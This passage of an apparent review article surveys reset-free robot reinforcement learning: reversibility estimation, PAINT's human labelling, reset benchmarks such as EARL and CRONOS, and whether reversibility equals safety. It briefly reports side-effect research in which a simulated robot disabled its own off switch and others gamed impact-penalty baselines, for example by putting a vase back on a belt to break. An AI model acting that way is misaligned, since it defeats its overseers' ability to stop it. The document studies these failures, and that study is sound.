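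Sorstkins and colleagues think the estimate did badly because these worlds contain many resets and many moves that leave the agent where it was. Cliff walking is also an odd test of reversibility because a fall is easy to undo. An agent that steps off the cliff from the starting square is immediately back on that square, while steady progress towards the goal looks irreversible.

On a robot, each rollback would be an external reset. Somebody would have to put the mug back moments after it fell, and Sorstkins and colleagues concede that rollbacks can be hard to provide outside a simulator.

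### A few questions to a person

PAINT, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022, relies on people to identify irreversible states. Earlier work on safe reinforcement learning had usually assumed that the learner could find out after every step whether its new state was safe, but a person could not answer that question three million times. For irreversible states, a few answers are enough to determine the rest.

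If a robot arm has lost a mug for good by step 750 of a 1,000-step run without resets, it has also lost it at every later step, because a way to recover from a later step would also have been a way to recover from step 750. Each run therefore has a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, which may be empty, and a person only has to find the boundary between them.

Binary search can find the step at which the robot entered a state it cannot leave. Suppose the mug fell at step 700 of a 1,000-step run. The person looks at step 500, where the mug is on the table, and then at step 750, where it is on the floor, so it fell between the two. It is still on the table at steps 625 and 687 but on the floor at step 718, and the person keeps halving the range until they find the exact step. A run of T steps takes about log₂ T questions, which is 10 for 1,000 steps and 17 for 100,000.

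The shortcut works only if "irreversible" means that no way back exists. Suppose the person instead had to say whether the arm had at least a 90% chance of getting the mug back. The answer would be no with the mug at the edge, where the chance is 86%, and yes again once the mug had returned to the centre. A run could switch between the two answers many times, and binary search would miss most of the switches. The method therefore cannot label states by their probability of return, which the planning methods use.

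### How PAINT uses the answers

The labels first change how the robot values its actions. Xie and colleagues keep the usual learning target, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, when the next state is reversible. When it is irreversible, they replace the target with

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is a small extra penalty. This is the total for receiving R_min − ε at every step forever, so the algorithm can fill it in at once, without any practice inside the trap. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, losing the mug is worth −10.

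If outcomes are not random, any ε above 0 gives every action that leads to a reversible state a higher value than every action that leads to a trap, whatever policy the robot follows. At γ = 0.99, the proof for random outcomes covers only bad actions that end in a trap more than 99% of the time, which excludes a push that loses the mug half the time.

Xie and colleagues also train a classifier on the labelled states to estimate whether a state is reversible, on a scale from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (reversible). When the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot requests a reset, and the person who resets it also answers the questions about the run that just ended. Until then, the method uses the classifier's estimates in place of the missing labels. In a version that treated unlabelled states as reversible, success on the mug task fell from almost 100% to about 60%.

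PAINT thus uses its classifier to detect a trap after the robot has entered it, and its learned values to help the robot avoid traps beforehand. It does not block dangerous actions. The robot avoids a push only if earlier training has given that push a low value, so at least one mug has to fall before the robot learns to avoid knocking mugs over.

Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the harm that a poor classifier can do. If its estimate is within δ of the truth in every state, the learned policy loses at most

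2δ (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best one. With the numbers above, this is 22,000δ. The values themselves range only from −10 to 100, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.005. A classifier that is confidently wrong about a single state has a δ of nearly 1. The theorem shows that accurate estimates are enough for a good policy, but it does not explain why the method worked with a classifier that was far from accurate.

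### What the simulations found in 2022

The tests covered four simulated tasks. In the maze, the robot could fall into trenches it could not leave, and it was reset every 500 steps. In the two manipulation tasks, it could permanently lose a mug or a peg. In the fourth, a running "cheetah" could flip onto its back.

| Task | Resets | Labels | Labels per reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 400 | 3,260 | 8 |
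| Mug | 80 | 1,021 | 13 |
| Peg | 124 | 2,083 | 17 |
| Cheetah | About 750 | 8,748 | 12 |

In the maze, 3,260 labels covered all 200,000 states the robot visited, whereas two earlier safe-learning methods needed a label for every state. The values in the last column are close to those expected from binary search on runs of these lengths.

On the mug and peg tasks, the robot asked for help about once in 25,000 steps, and less often as training went on. Leave No Trace (the method with early aborts) and Reversibility-Aware Exploration both needed more resets, in some cases 15 times as many. The comparisons are not quite even, because these two methods learn without labels. Xie and colleagues also had to add a rule for requesting resets to Reversibility-Aware Exploration, which Grinsztajn and colleagues had not designed for this purpose. On the mug task, the robot also had 1,000 examples of irreversible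 states before it started training.

In the cheetah experiment, PAINT needed about as many resets as a version that was told after every step whether the robot was on its back and requested help as soon as it was. The classifier was therefore nearly as good as perfect knowledge at detecting that the robot was already trapped, at least when the trap was this obvious.

By the end of training in the maze, the classifier marked only the route to the goal as reversible and everything else as stuck, including open areas that the robot could easily leave. This mistake did no harm because the robot didn't need to visit those areas. The false warnings kept it on its route and reduced how much it explored. The same mistake would cause problems for a robot that later received a new goal, because it would avoid usable ground and call for help whenever it strayed there.

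The opposite mistake, classifying a trap as a reversible state, is worse. It may happen if the robot meets its first traps late in training. The robot then does not call for help, so nobody comes to supply the labels that would correct the classifier. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On the mug and peg tasks, automatic resets every 200,000 and 100,000 steps respectively limited how long the robot could stay stuck, but at ten steps a second even the shorter interval is almost three hours.

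### Judging by behaviour

A classifier of states may have to learn each trap separately. A mug on the floor to the left of the table has different coordinates from one behind the arm's base, but the arm may respond to both in the same way, by reaching out, closing its gripper on nothing and trying again. Sang-Hyun Lee (2025), in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, uses this similarity in a method called RSA, which encodes the robot's behaviour in a state instead of the state itself.

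RSA aims to detect and avoid irreversible states without task-specific knowledge. Lee and Seo (2023), in *Self-Supervised Curriculum Generation for Autonomous Reinforcement Learning without Task-Specific Knowledge*, had already criticised earlier methods for relying on such knowledge, for example on predefined starting states. RSA also directs practice towards states that are neither too hard nor too easy for the robot's current ability. Sang-Hyun Lee found that RSA outperformed existing methods with fewer manual resets, in environments with and without irreversible states.

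Behaviour is a plausible signal for detecting a trap, because fruitless reaching looks much the same wherever the mug has gone. It is less promising for predicting one, since the robot has to act in a state before there is any behaviour to encode. It may also be hard to tell a trap from a lack of skill by behaviour alone. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, which hovered just above a cube it could have picked up, behaved much like an arm whose cube is out of reach. This may not matter much when deciding when to call a person, because both arms need help. It does matter if the robot learns to avoid every state it has so far handled badly.

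*When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (Zhang and Weihs, 2023) also uses no labels. The agent requests a reset when measures computed from its own experience indicate an irreversible change, instead of getting one after every attempt.

### From simulated traps to real ones

Xie and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work, and the experiments in *There Is No Turning Back* and *Learning to Undo* used only games and toy problems. Several features of these experiments would be missing on a real workbench.

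The simulated robots knew the exact position of the mug or peg, and the traps were simple regions: outside a line, off the table, or tilted by more than 120 degrees. A small network can learn a boundary like that from a few thousand points. A real robot usually has camera images instead, and a mug hidden behind the gripper is out of sight just like one that has fallen off the table. Cameras also create a problem for methods that learn from the order of events. Shadows on a table move in the same direction all afternoon, so a network could learn to order images by the shadows instead of learning what the robot can undo.

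Labelling would also take up people's time. At ten seconds per question, the mug task would need nearly three hours of answers and the cheetah about a day. Asking for labels only where the classifier is unsure could greatly reduce this time. Xie and colleagues tried this only in the maze, where it cut the number of labels from more than 3,000 to fewer than 100, with similar success.

People also make mistakes. A wrong first answer sends the binary search into the wrong half of the run and may cause it to mislabel hundreds of states. Xie and colleagues simulated such mistakes by labelling trench states reversible one time in five. To reduce the effect of these errors, they asked about ten neighbouring states each time and took the majority answer, which multiplies the number of questions. The robot then succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 80% when the errors instead labelled safe states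 near the trenches irreversible.

A person may not know whether a state is irreversible, because that depends on whether any policy could get the robot back, including policies it has not learned yet. This is easy to judge for a mug on the floor but hard for a peg wedged against a box. In the simulations, the designers settled such cases by definition. They labelled the cheetah's state irreversible as soon as it was on its back, although a more skilful robot might have learned to right itself.

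Another problem would be the random actions that PAINT has the robot take after it detects a trap. The robot does this for 300 steps on the manipulation tasks, because varied examples of stuck states improve the classifier, and in the maze it learned more slowly without them. A real arm that has just jammed its gripper under a shelf should keep still. If the detection was wrong, 300 random movements near the edge of a table could also cause an irreversible failure.

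Finally, all the traps in these tests were visible in the state, whereas damage to the robot itself often is not. A gear with a cracked tooth can look and move normally for weeks, so neither the robot nor the person answering its questions would know that the robot had entered a state it could not leave.

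## How many resets does robot learning need, and which ones?

Even a robot that recognised every dead end would sometimes need a reset when it was not stuck. Suppose an arm is learning to push a mug from the centre of a table onto a coaster. If the mug falls on the floor, a reset frees the arm from a dead end. If the mug reaches the coaster, a reset returns it to the centre so the arm can practise the whole push again. Without this, a robot may stay at its goal, like the one that kept its ball in the cup. A reset can also vary the starting state by putting the mug somewhere new. Zhang and Weihs point out that a reset can place a mobile robot in a room it has never visited, or in a different home.

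Of the three jobs a reset does, only escape always requires outside help. The arm can pull the mug off the coaster itself, and its clumsy pushes will leave the mug in many new places. Episodic training does all three jobs after every attempt, so it doesn't show which ones the learner needed. Researchers have tried to find out by resetting less often.

### An early benchmark

In 2021, Sharma and colleagues released EARL (Environments for Autonomous Reinforcement Learning), a set of six simulated tasks with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. They score each method on its average reward during training, which matters for a cleaning robot that learns on the job, and on how well the finished policy performs when deployed from the usual starting states.

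A robot can score well during training and still fail when deployed. On a door-closing task, a robot that learned only a forward policy, for closing the door, averaged 0.37 points per step during training, slightly more than the 0.33 of a robot that also learned to open it. When deployed, the first robot never closed the door and the second always did. The first had probably spent much of its training beside a door that was already closed, earning points without practicing how to close it.

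Sharma and colleagues also lengthened the interval between resets for a standard algorithm from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. A simulated "cheetah" learned much worse, although it was running on an endless plain and had nothing to escape from or repeat. This happened because the algorithm calculates each value estimate from the next one, so errors build up along a long chain. Breaking the chain every 1,000 steps largely solved the problem. The same change did not help a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish had to leave the target before it could practise reaching it again. Some of the apparent need for resets therefore comes from a weakness in the learning algorithm that better software can remove.

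### What happens to a pre-trained robot policy

EARL's policies started from scratch or from a few demonstrations. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues used their benchmark CRONOS to test whether large pre-trained policies work better when resets are rare. CRONOS has four simulated scenes, each with two objects and two receptacles. Each task is to put a given object on a given receptacle, so there are four tasks per scene and 16 in total. Each attempt lasts 80 steps, and the next task starts with the objects wherever the last one left them. A scene reset places the objects at random among 16 fixed positions.

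Wu and colleagues trained two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, with three reset intervals. They tested the models on single tasks from freshly arranged scenes, so a low score means the model had learned little, not that objects were out of reach during the test.

| Scene reset during training | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| After every task (80 steps) | 65% | 65% |
| After every 4 tasks (320 steps) | 37% | 25% |
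| After every 32 tasks (2,560 steps) | 0% | 2% |

Pre-training did not make the models robust to rare resets. During training, success was highest just after each reset and then declined, because the robot scattered the objects until some fell off the table or ended up beyond its reach. It then could not complete tasks with those objects and received no reward to learn from. The arm's position also drifted. The demonstrations used in pre-training usually start from one fixed pose, but in continuous training each task began in the pose where the last one ended.

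### Which resets helped

Wu and colleagues then tried several remedies on SpatialVLA. The easiest was to return only the arm to its standard pose between tasks. This raised success by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every 320 steps and by 10 points when it was reset every 2,560 steps. They kept the arm reset in all their later experiments. Telrandhe and Sharma also found this step essential on their real arm.

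They also tried resetting the scene often at first and rarely afterwards. With a reset every 320 steps for the first 600,000 steps and every 2,560 steps after that, the model reached 40%, compared with 14% when the interval was 2,560 throughout. On object positions not seen in training, it reached 32% instead of 8%. This schedule is useful if help is available mainly at the beginning, but the early phase alone requires 1,875 resets, about eight times as many as the longer interval would have used over the same period.

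The most effective remedy was to reset the scene when it became unrecoverable. At the end of each task, a script checked whether any object had fallen off the table or lay outside the robot's workspace, and reset the scene if so. Combined with the usual reset every 2,560 steps, this raised success from 14% to 64%, almost the same as with a reset after every task. Rare resets had therefore hurt the model mainly by leaving it stuck in unrecoverable scenes, and it did not need to return to the same start after every attempt.

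Such a check could succeed just by triggering more resets, so Wu and colleagues compared the strategies again with a budget of 1,000 resets each. Resetting unrecoverable scenes still gave the best results, with or without additional periodic resets.

A learned reset, in which the model alternated between its normal tasks and putting the object back on the table, did no better than periodic resets alone. When the model also practised moving the object to the other receptacle, it failed to learn any task. Wu and colleagues explain that these extra tasks were as hard to learn as the original ones and that the robot could lose objects while practising them. The result is evidence against simply adding a reset task to a model's training. It is weaker evidence against Leave No Trace, because the learned reset, as they describe it, lacks the early abort meant to prevent such losses.

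All these failures were simulated, so an object that fell off the table did not break, and putting it back took no effort. The experiments therefore measure how many resets the model needed, but not the effort or damage they would involve on a real robot. The check acts only after an object has gone, and it reads the exact position of every object from the simulator. Wu and colleagues leave a camera-based version to future work.

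### The benefits of an untidy scene

Resetting less often also had an advantage. Wu and colleagues trained both models for 2.9 million steps, with a reset either after every task or after every four tasks, and tested them in scenes unlike any that a reset had produced. In some of these scenes objects overlapped or touched, and in others the simulator dropped the objects onto the table from above.

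| Test scene | Model | Reset after every task | Reset after every 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping objects | OpenVLA | 55.4% | 59.3% |
| Overlapping objects | SpatialVLA | 55.2% | 64.3% |
| Dropped objects | OpenVLA | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Dropped objects | SpatialVLA | 51.2% | 55.0% |

The differences are modest, but they all favour the models trained with a quarter as many resets. The advantage was larger when the robot had to do four tasks in a row without a reset. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training with rarer resets and 26% after episodic training, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18%. On the fourth, rarer resets nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's.

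EARL had reported a similar result five years earlier. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from positions all over the table, the performance of an episodically trained policy fell by 37.4%, compared with 14.3% for a policy trained alongside a reset policy and 2% for one trained with a curriculum of starting points.

In both benchmarks, the disorder the robot created gave it varied starting states without extra effort. A fixed reset can reduce that variety by returning the robot to the same few positions. But disorder helps only while the objects stay within reach. The CRONOS comparison used a reset every four tasks and gives no evidence that a model left alone for 32 tasks would generalise better.

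### When 635 resets were enough

Zhang and Weihs were much more optimistic about how many resets a robot needs. They argue that robots lose most of their training time in "near-irreversible" states, from which the robot's current policy has less than some small probability ε of reaching its goal within N steps. The set of these states changes as the robot learns. For example, a state with a peg at the very edge of a table may be near-irreversible early in training but not later.

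A simulated arm that had already learned to insert a peg almost perfectly demonstrated the problem. It continued training with a full reset only about once in 3.5 million steps, plus an immediate reset whenever the peg fell off the table. Its success rate fell steadily, then jumped back to nearly 100% at the next full reset. The sudden recovery suggests that the arm had kept its skill. Most of its failed attempts took place near the edge of the table, where it had pushed the peg.

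In another experiment, Zhang and Weihs trained arms on the peg task with a reset every 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 250,000 steps. The arms with frequent resets learned in far fewer steps, but all the arms were about equally successful after the same number of resets.

The earlier example of an arm that eventually drops its mug shows how this can happen. The mug stays on the table for 45 steps on average. If a person puts the mug back every 320 steps, the arm gets about 45 steps of useful practice per visit. If the person comes every 2,560 steps, the arm still gets about 45 and wastes the other 98% of its time. With a visit every 80 steps, it gets 38. As long as the arm drops the mug this quickly, the number of resets largely determines how much it can practise.

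Resetting on demand becomes more valuable as the arm improves. An arm that drops the mug only once in 450 steps gets 450 steps of practice from each reset, because a person resets the scene only after the mug falls. This probably partly explains why resetting unrecoverable scenes did so well in CRONOS, even with a fixed number of resets.

The simplest version of Zhang and Weihs's label-free detector measures how much the recorded states vary over 300 steps. If the variation stays below a threshold for two such periods in a row, the robot requests a reset. Zhang and Weihs also replaced the separate forward and reset policies with a single policy that receives a new random goal every few hundred steps, which keeps the robot from settling at one goal.

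Timing resets well made a large difference when a mobile robot learned to put an apple on a plate. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the robot learned about as quickly as with the detector but needed three times as many resets. With a reset every 5,000 steps, it used about as many resets as with the detector but had a very low success rate.

Their most striking result comes from navigation. They tested a robot on 1,800 searches for objects such as televisions, in 15 simulated homes it had not seen.

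| Training | Resets after 100 million steps | Success after 50 million steps | Success after 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset when the detector asks | 635 | 21.6% | 55.1% |
| Reset every 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 24.6% | 41.8% |
| No resets after the start | 60 | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Standard episodic training | 2 million | 43.1% | 50.4% |

The robot with the detector ended slightly ahead of standard training with 99.97% fewer resets, but it learned more slowly early on and was far behind at the halfway point. Zhang and Weihs call these results preliminary. The comparison also includes a second difference. A robot that wrongly announced it had found the object received a penalty and carried on, whereas in standard training the attempt ended.

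Navigation has no irreversible states, because the robot cannot break or lose anything and can always drive back. Training also ran in 60 homes at once, which provided plenty of variety before the first reset. The result shows that a robot can learn without being returned to the start after every attempt, but it is not evidence that 635 resets would be enough where the robot can lose the object it needs.

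### Turning round and trying again

*Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) concentrates on repetition. Its robot alternates between going to the goal and returning to the start, like robots with a reset policy. But it can also turn round before it arrives, if it already knows the rest of the way. The method estimates the robot's competence as

F = γ^k,

where k is the number of steps that the present policy needs to reach its current goal. With γ = 0.99, F is 0.90 at ten steps from the goal and 0.37 at 100 steps. On some of its trips, after a minimum number of steps, the robot turns round with probability F(1 − β^t) at each step. Here t is the length of the trip so far, and β, between 0 and 1, prevents it from turning back too soon. The robot therefore spends less time on ground it has mastered.

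On four EARL tasks, this method did better overall than earlier methods that rarely reset. On the door-closing and peg-insertion tasks, it matched or beat training with frequent resets. An important part of the improvement came from a correction in the learning algorithm, which treats a change of direction like a time limit so that the learner still counts the reward that would have followed. Removing this correction hurt performance more than removing the early changes of direction.

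The success on the peg task is relevant to a dispute about why robots do badly when resets are rare. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to exploration, because a robot left alone drifts away from the states that matter, while Zhang and Weihs blame near-irreversible states. Better exploration and a corrected learning rule were enough to solve EARL's version of the task, where barriers keep the peg on the table. Zhang and Weihs removed the barriers and worked from camera images, so each explanation may be right for the task it was tested on. None of the test tasks in *Intelligent Switching* contained irreversible states, and the paper warns that its more aggressive exploration could cause problems where they exist.

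Resets can also come too early. When a simulated robot learns to navigate among obstacles, training normally resets the scene after every collision. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead allows K collisions per episode. With K = 2, the robot continues from where it is after the first collision and is reset after the second. Each collision still earns −10 points, and the learning algorithm treats it as the end of an attempt when calculating values, so the robot does not learn that crashing is acceptable.

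With K = 2, the robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with immediate resets. Its final success rate was 96% instead of 93% in the training environment, and 80% instead of 74% in an unfamiliar one. These are averages over ten training runs, and any collision counted as a failure in the tests. The extra attempts let the robot keep practicing in narrow passages, whereas an immediate reset would have moved it away.

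Allowing more collisions before a reset (a higher K) did not always help. The robot did worse throughout training with K = 50 than with immediate resets. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot fills its memory with nearly identical crashes. When they discarded collisions in which the robot's heading had changed by less than three degrees, the choice of K mattered much less. The number of crashes still rose steeply, from 231 at K = 2 to 5,587 at K = 50. These crashes all happened in simulation, and Wang and colleagues used real robots only to test the finished policies.

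### Why the answers differ

Rare resets ruined learning in CRONOS but did little harm elsewhere, mostly because the tasks differed.

| Work | Can the robot lose the task for good? | What triggers a reset | Policy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, objects leave the workspace | A timer, or a script that reads exact positions | Pre-trained on demonstrations |
| Zhang and Weihs, navigation | No | Little variation in recent states | Pre-trained vision, untrained behaviour |
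| *Intelligent Switching* | No | A timer, every 100,000 steps or more | Untrained, with recorded demonstrations on three of four tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | No, but it can get stuck against an obstacle | Success, a time limit or K collisions | Untrained |

The need for resets also depends on how irreversible states are detected. A script that checks whether an object is off the table will miss a peg that lies at the edge, where a weak policy cannot use it. Zhang and Weihs found that a version of PAINT, which learns from labelled irreversible states, did much worse on a normal table than on a narrow one. A badly pushed peg fell off the narrow table and triggered a reset, whereas on the normal table it stayed near the edge and was labelled recoverable. Their own detector can identify such cases, but like other methods based on behaviour, it may mistake a lack of skill for a state the robot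 cannot leave.

The starting policy affects both how soon a robot loses its objects and which resets it needs. The models in CRONOS had learned from demonstrations with a fixed arm pose, so they depended on an arm reset that a policy trained from varied poses might not need. Fang and colleagues deliberately assume some initial competence. Their real robot practised only tasks that the current scene allowed, and it needed a person about once in 15 attempts, or every 12 minutes on average. That interval is shorter than the longest one in CRONOS, but the person stepped in only when a particular problem arose.

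Telrandhe and Sharma have begun to compare such rules on hardware. Under one rule, their arm called for help only when the cube was outside both areas where it could work. Under the other, it also called after two failures in a row. The success rate was 79% under the first rule and 66% under the second, which needed twice as many calls per success. With only five sessions of about ten minutes each, the difference could be due to chance. But the records suggest that the additional calls did not help because the arm could usually just try again. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall rate of 28 in 47.

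## Does being able to return mean being safe?

An arm that can try again needs no help, but it may already have done some damage. Several of the views treat "reversible" and "safe" as nearly the same thing. Eysenbach and colleagues based their early aborts on the intuition that reversible sequences of actions are safe, and Sorstkins and colleagues call reversibility a powerful organising principle for safety. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes the problem as avoiding changes that permanently damage the robot or its surroundings, which leaves out temporary harm.

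Suppose a robot arm works in a kitchen. Sliding a mug along the counter is recoverable and harmless, since the arm can slide it back. Swinging into a person is recoverable, since the arm can then return to its starting position, but it is harmful. Cutting a carrot, gluing a handle or pouring milk into a sauce is irreversible but wanted. Knocking over a vase and breaking it is irreversible and harmful.

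Requiring the robot to always be able to return gives the right answer for the mug and the vase, but the wrong one for hitting a person and cutting the carrot. If the arm always gets home after hitting somebody, the blow meets the δ-safe condition even at δ = 1. Cutting the carrot fails the condition at any δ above 0 if "home" includes a whole carrot. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*: a robot that must keep its starting state reachable is not allowed to break an egg, even to make an omelette its owner wants.

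Being able to return may also be of little use if it takes too much time or energy. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore call an action reversible within a budget of k points only if the robot can undo every possible outcome using at most k points. They distinguish the fewest points a recovery might take from the most points that a plan sure to work eventually might take. If an arm's grasp at a fallen mug fails half the time and each try uses 1 point, the recovery might take only 1 point, but the worst case has no limit. This is useful to know before acting. But the budget covers only the recovery, so an action that hits somebody can still count as reversible if the robot can pull its arm back within the budget.

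### Return depends on what the robot records

Suppose a robot arm records only its own joint angles and the position of a pan on a glass hob. It drags the pan 20 cm to the right and 20 cm back, which scratches the glass. The recorded state is the same before and after the trip, with the arm at home and the pan at 0 cm, even though the glass has changed. The arm therefore passes any test of return that uses this record, even after a hundred such trips. If the designer adds the number of scratches to the record, the same trip leads from 0 scratches to 1, and no policy can bring the count back to 0.

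The robot's state description can also leave out a hot motor, a worn gear or a bystander who is now afraid of the robot. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot has to infer from noisy sensors whether it has reset the scene, and they suggest counting a reset as successful if nobody can distinguish the end state from the start. For the scratched hob, the result depends on whether the camera can see the scratch.

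Recording everything would be no better, because if the record included the date, the robot could never return to any earlier state, and even standing still would be irreversible. Somebody has to decide which differences matter. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein stressed the need for a meaningful description of the state. But choosing what to record brings back part of the list of harms that defenders of returnability hoped to do without.

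Real robots have the same gap. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot that observed its motor angles, motion-sensor readings and recent actions. These inputs don't measure wear directly, so they added a separate filter to smooth jerky motor commands. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls of a two-legged robot. After most of them, the robot was running its controller again within 3 to 5 seconds, and the only damage was two failures caused by loose screws and glue. Screws can work loose over many falls, even if each fall looks harmless because the robot is soon back on its feet.

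Unrecorded damage can also distort a robot's estimate of whether it can return. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) remove whole legs from simulated robots during training, which greatly changes how the robots move. A reset policy that learned to return on undamaged legs may fail on a damaged one, but its learned reset value will stay high until the robot has failed a few times.

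### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more flexible measure in 2018. They do not ask whether the robot can get back to one particular state. They ask how many states it can no longer reach because of what it did. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which without discounting is the best achievable probability of ever getting from x to y. If s_t is the present state and s′_t is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing, the relative reachability penalty is

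d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 ),

where |S| is the number of states. The robot receives its task reward minus β times this penalty, where the designer chooses β.

Suppose the kitchen has only three features: the mug is on the left or the right, the carrot is whole or cut, and the vase is intact or broken. That makes eight states, and a robot that has done nothing can reach them all. Once it has cut the carrot, it can no longer reach the four states with a whole carrot, so the penalty is 4/8.

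| What the arm does | Kind of action | Must always be able to return | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides the mug | Recoverable, harmless | Allowed | 0 |
| Hits a person and goes home | Recoverable, harmful | Allowed | 0 |
| Cuts the carrot | Irreversible, wanted | Forbidden | 0.5 |
| Breaks the vase | Irreversible, harmful | Forbidden | 0.5 |

The penalty is the same for the carrot and the vase, so only the task reward distinguishes them. Say the cut carrot is worth 10 points, a shortcut through the vase saves time worth 1 point, and β = 8, with the penalty applied once at the end. If the arm cuts the carrot and goes round the vase, it scores 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. If it also breaks the vase, it can reach only two of the eight states and scores 11 − 8 × 0.75 = 5, so the arm goes round.

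A simpler penalty of 1 whenever the baseline is out of reach would give 10 − 8 = 2 for going round and 11 − 8 = 3 for the shortcut, because cutting the carrot already incurs the full penalty and the shortcut adds nothing to it. The main advantage of relative reachability is that it still penalises further irreversible effects after the first, which matters for any robot whose job includes an irreversible step.

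But the advantage shrinks as the job gets bigger. With ten carrots instead of one, the robot can reach only one state in 1,024 once it has cut them all. Breaking the vase halves that fraction, which adds 1/2,048 to the penalty. Even at β = 100, where the penalty would cancel almost the whole reward for ten carrots, breaking the vase would lower the robot's score by only 0.05 points. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others and suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. That would help protect the vase, but people would again have to specify which states matter.

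Relative reachability does not penalize a robot arm for hitting a person. With discounting, changes that take a long time to undo also incur a small penalty, but this applies equally to carrying a mug to the far end of the counter.

### What should the robot compare with?

The choice of baseline also causes problems. Krakovna and colleagues first used the starting state as the baseline, in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot took the dish off the belt, because once the customer had eaten the sushi, the robot could no longer return to the starting state.

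Comparing each state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing solves this problem but creates another. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off the belt, and the robot earned a reward for taking it off. With discounting, the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, and an intact one therefore counted as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both behaviours by comparing each state with the result of doing nothing for the last step only, and by projecting both situations forward to include delayed effects.

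Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) described a case that this repair misses. A robot has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives the penalty when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing more, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. But the robot then closes the door to restore what would have happened without it, and the earlier robot put the vase back on the belt for the same reason. No baseline in these papers clearly handles both cases correctly.

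Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty when compared with the crash. In another test, the robot could disable its own off switch. It did so when it was compared with inaction and penalized only for lost options. It left the switch alone when it was penalized for any change in its options, including gains, but such a penalty also discourages improvements. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) groups relative reachability with attainable utility, which compares how well the robot could pursue a set of chosen goals. Robots using attainable utility behaved the same way under the two kinds of penalty in the off-switch test.

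The 2020 method rewards the robot for remaining able to do a range of possible later tasks, and returning to the start is just one of them. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode in four grid worlds. In the box world, every route to the goal moves a box irreversibly, but only one jams it into a corner. In the coin worlds, collecting a coin is irreversible.

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
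|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For later tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| For later tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return helped only where the robot could do its job without any irreversible step. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins, a much smaller setting than a real kitchen. With the network that replaced it, the robot still caused about one side effect per episode. The side-effect counts also come from the last 1,000 episodes of at least 50,000, so they leave out any damage the robot did while it was learning.

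### Resets measure labour and violations measure harm

The confusion between returning and being safe also affects how researchers score their methods. Xie and colleagues judge a method mainly by how good its policy is after a given number of interventions. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, prove that the total number of resets can grow more slowly than time, which they want because resets take human effort. Both approaches measure labour, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues count constraint violations. Coursey and colleagues penalise a simulated robot for every step in which it runs faster than about 3.2 m/s or, in another task, for tipping over a coffee mug. A speeding robot can slow down without help, so a count of resets would miss the speeding.

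A method can improve one measure and worsen the other. Suppose three versions of an arm each make 1,000 attempts at packing a shelf.

| Version | External resets | Force-limit violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 5 |
| Learned reset that drags objects back from corners | 10 | 30 |
| Gentler grip | 70 | 1 |

Compared with ordinary training, the learned reset saves 30 manual resets but presses too hard 25 more times. If a manual reset takes one minute of work, the learned reset is the best choice only when pressing too hard does less than 1.2 minutes' worth of damage each time. The gentle grip drops more objects and is the best choice only when that damage exceeds 7.5 minutes. Between those two values, ordinary training is best. If a paper reported only the number of manual resets, the learned reset would look best in every case, including one where the arm is pressing against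 somebody's hand.

Navigation tests by Wang and colleagues had a similar result. Their simulated robot crashed 24 times as often when it was allowed 50 collisions before each reset instead of two. Dividing the crashes by the number allowed per reset gives at most about 111 resets triggered by crashes with the limit of 50, compared with 115 with the limit of two.

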